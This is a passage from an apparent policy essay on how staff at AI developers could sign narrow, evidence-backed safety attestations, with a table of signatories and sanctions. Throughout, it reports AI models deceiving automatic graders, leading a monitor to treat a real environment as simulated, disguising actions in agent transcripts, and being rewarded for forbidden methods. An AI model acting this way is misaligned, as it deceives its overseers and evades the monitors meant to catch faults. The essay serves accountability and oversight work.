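Defenders of testing can reply that tests still have value as evidence, even if that evidence is weak in some cases. The argument against testing is strongest for a model that hides its aims almost perfectly, and the models of 2026 did not. OpenAI found that the models in the Hugging Face attack wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive automatic graders. A reviewer who reads that reasoning can catch much that a test score would miss.

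That reply is right about the OpenAI models but less reassuring about monitoring in general. When Anthropic tried newer monitors on its own incidents, one type missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's audits before release had not indicated such serious misbehaviour either.

One could also reply that the law does not require companies to prove the absence of hidden aims. California's SB 53, for example, mainly requires a company to describe how it assesses and manages risk, which it can do truthfully without such proof. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a company can satisfy a law with documents even if outsiders cannot verify the underlying safety claim. Their argument therefore counts much more against draft A than against draft B, which states only what the signatory knows after certain inquiries.

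Researchers can also look inside a model with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In one set of experiments that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. But if only one response in 1,000 is deceptive, then among 100,000 responses the probes would correctly flag about 97 and wrongly flag about 1,000. Someone would have to examine all the flagged responses before a signatory could say what she knew.

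Outside evaluators usually lack the access needed to run such probes, and Seth and Sankarapu do not think research on models' internal workings is mature enough to close the gap alone. Anthropic's own analyses of this kind gave only weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements differed from its internal state. An evaluation lead could attach such results to draft B but should present them as one more piece of evidence.

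### Safety cases as evidence

Unlike a list of test results, a safety case tries to explain why the results show that a model is safe enough to use. It is a structured argument in which each claim rests on evidence or on narrower claims. Seth and Sankarapu accept safety cases based on behavioural tests as evidence for narrow properties, but not for the absence of hidden aims.

The safety case for one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests could have started with the claim that the test would not harm outsiders. Three narrower claims could have supported it:

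- The test machines cannot reach the internet.
- The instructions tell the model which systems it may attack.
- A monitor will stop the test if the model goes further.

Writing down the argument would have exposed a weakness before anyone signed. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on the first of these claims, the configuration of the environment. It has since asked outside partners to check the configuration before every evaluation, state the limits in the instructions and monitor tests as they run. They should also confirm that the model can solve the task in principle, because an agent with an impossible task may look for a solution elsewhere. OpenAI found this in its own tests, where no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent were among those 198.

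A safety case also lets different people sign for different claims. An engineer can sign that she tried to reach the internet and failed, without vouching for the whole argument. Someone more senior can sign that the argument considers the known failures. If the engineer's claim is false, the senior signatory can see which conclusions depended on it.

But a well-argued safety case can still rest on an untested assumption. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. An officer who signed the statement "our models carry these filters" in March 2026 could have believed it and still been wrong about a large amount of use. The safety case would have needed a claim about where the filters ran, supported by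 logs.

Attempts to defeat a safeguard are usually better evidence of how well it works than a description of it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) describes how a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A security lead could attach a report of such a test to her statement, with the date her team fixed each vulnerability.

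### When agents write most of the code

Draft C refers to "my work", but an engineer's own work is becoming harder to define. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's August Risk Report said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to the company's main software. An engineer may give an agent a task in the morning and accept hundreds of lines of code in the afternoon without reading them all.

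She can still vouch for what she controlled, such as the instructions and permissions she gave the agent, the checks she ran, and whether she read the result. She cannot honestly say that the code contains no hidden fault, and she could not always have said so about her own code either. She might usefully state, "I gave the agents only the permissions listed, ran the checks listed and recorded every failure." This is closer than draft C to the specific oaths that reduced cheating in experiments.

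Her manager can report how much human review took place. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose how human experts review changes to the systems that train frontier models, and what proportion of those changes they review. They also want developers to disclose whether models usually work without human direction for seconds, hours or days. These are good subjects for an attestation because a company can answer from its records.

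The proportion matters because reading a small share of the changes offers little protection against a rare fault. Suppose agents make 800 changes in a week and experts read 100 of them at random. If one change is dangerous, there is a 12.5 percent chance that an expert reads it, and the expert may still miss the fault. The manager could truthfully sign a statement that experts had read 100 of the 800 changes, which would be much clearer than "We reviewed the changes."

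Companies will probably use other agents to review the remaining 700. The manager should name the model that did the review and say how well it works. To measure this, her team could plant 50 known faults and count how many the model finds. Without such a check, she has little basis for relying on it. METR had a similar problem at OpenAI, where it had so many long transcripts that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents it described as often unreliable.

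Developers can object that these figures would show competitors how they work. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They note that SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A signed account of human review could accompany those summaries.

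### Who could sign what

No single employee could have completed draft B well in any of these cases. The table divides that draft into narrower statements. The deadlines and sanctions are suggestions, and the sanctions would supplement existing law on fraud and false statements.

| Signatory | What she can know and state | Evidence to attach | When to renew or correct | Fitting sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
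| Evaluation lead | Which tests ran on which version, every result, and what the tests could not rule out | Test logs, a list of omitted tests, and the check of internet access | Renew for each new version and before each series of dangerous tests; correct within three days of a contrary result | Loss of authority to approve tests for knowingly omitting a result |
| Training lead | Known faults in training tasks, signs that the model learned to cheat, and how much of the work humans reviewed | Records of flagged tasks, including those that reviewers dismissed | Renew before each major training run; correct when staff find a serious fault | Loss of authority to approve training for concealment; a company fine for careless records |
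| Security lead | Which boundaries her team tested, all serious alerts, and any known access to outside systems | Alert log, reasons for closing alerts, and results of escape tests | Renew every quarter and before restarting after a break-in; correct within a day of learning of outside access | A personal fine for failing to take reasonable steps |
| Counsel | Which reporting duties the company has identified, and whom it has told about each known incident | Register of notices with dates | Renew every quarter; correct within a day of finding a missed notice | Professional discipline for a knowing falsehood |
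| Chief executive | What she asked the others, what she read, and that she told the board and auditor about every serious weakness she knew of | The other statements, her questions, and any unresolved objections | Renew every quarter and before each major release; correct when she learns of a material error | Repayment of bonuses if the company must withdraw a statement because of misconduct; prosecution for a knowing lie |
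| Outside auditor | What she examined, what the company withheld, and what she concluded | Terms of the audit, sources of data, and limits of the methods | Renew every year and after a serious incident; withdraw a finding when its assumptions fail | Loss of accreditation for a knowing or reckless certificate |

The training lead's statement would have covered warning signs that a test of the finished model can miss. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models in training for using forbidden methods, and that such behaviour increased during one of the training runs behind the research prototype. Anthropic staff froze changes to training tasks for about a month in spring 2026 and flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks in use for various problems. Some reviewers had wrongly dismissed automatic warnings, so some flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. A regulator might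 learn more from the list of dismissed warnings than from the list of accepted ones.

Anthropic also required its staff to recertify repaired training tasks before using them. A legal requirement to sign for such checks could therefore build on existing practice, though a legislature would have to decide how serious a fault must be to count.

Counsel should not attest that the model is safe, because she is not trained to judge that. The evaluation and security leads should report the facts about an incident to the regulator themselves, not only through counsel. American law often protects communications with lawyers, so a company may be able to keep some of an investigation's results confidential when the investigators work for its lawyers, as OpenAI's outside experts on the Hugging Face attack did, including the security firm CrowdStrike.

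The chief executive, by contrast, depends on what others tell her. In early July, OpenAI's leaders in charge of incident response apparently had less information than the staff on call. Her statement should therefore include the questions she asked and the answers she received. If engineers disagree about whether to stop the tests, she should attach the objection even if she overrules it.

METR's report on the attack is a good model for an auditor's statement because it is open about its limits. OpenAI chose the dates METR could investigate, and those dates excluded the warning signs in May. METR's team spent six days on site over three visits. After METR criticised gaps in the early data, OpenAI provided more. OpenAI could redact confidential information, but the report states whether the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

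METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the investigation. It examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7 percent of them, always on a small scale. OpenAI reported that the attempts it observed did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately saw. METR and OpenAI may have examined different records. An auditor who has to sign a statement should ask for logs that the agents could not alter.

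Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance. They recommend that frontier developers start with the first, which they describe as the peak of current practice, and that the most advanced companies aim for the second in the near term. An auditor's certificate should state its level of assurance, because readers may otherwise assume that the auditor has ruled out deception by the company.

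Personal sanctions could make staff less willing to report problems, because an engineer who expects a prosecutor to read her list of failures has a reason to leave some out. Anthropic describes its review as "blameless", a common engineering approach in which people investigate a failure without punishing those who made mistakes. Investigators outside a company have other aims. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and that other states asked OpenAI to preserve documents.

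METR faced a related pressure because it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators. It admits that this affected some of its drafting choices, but it stands by its conclusions.

Sanctions for the people who supply the facts should therefore mainly punish hiding a failure or leaving a known error uncorrected. Someone who reports a failure on time should face no penalty for reporting it, even if her earlier statement was wrong. OpenAI (2026) added dated updates to its first public account of the attack, and a signatory could correct her statement in the same way without erasing the original. The company would remain liable for the harm, and the engineer would still need legal protection if the company dismissed her for what she had listed.
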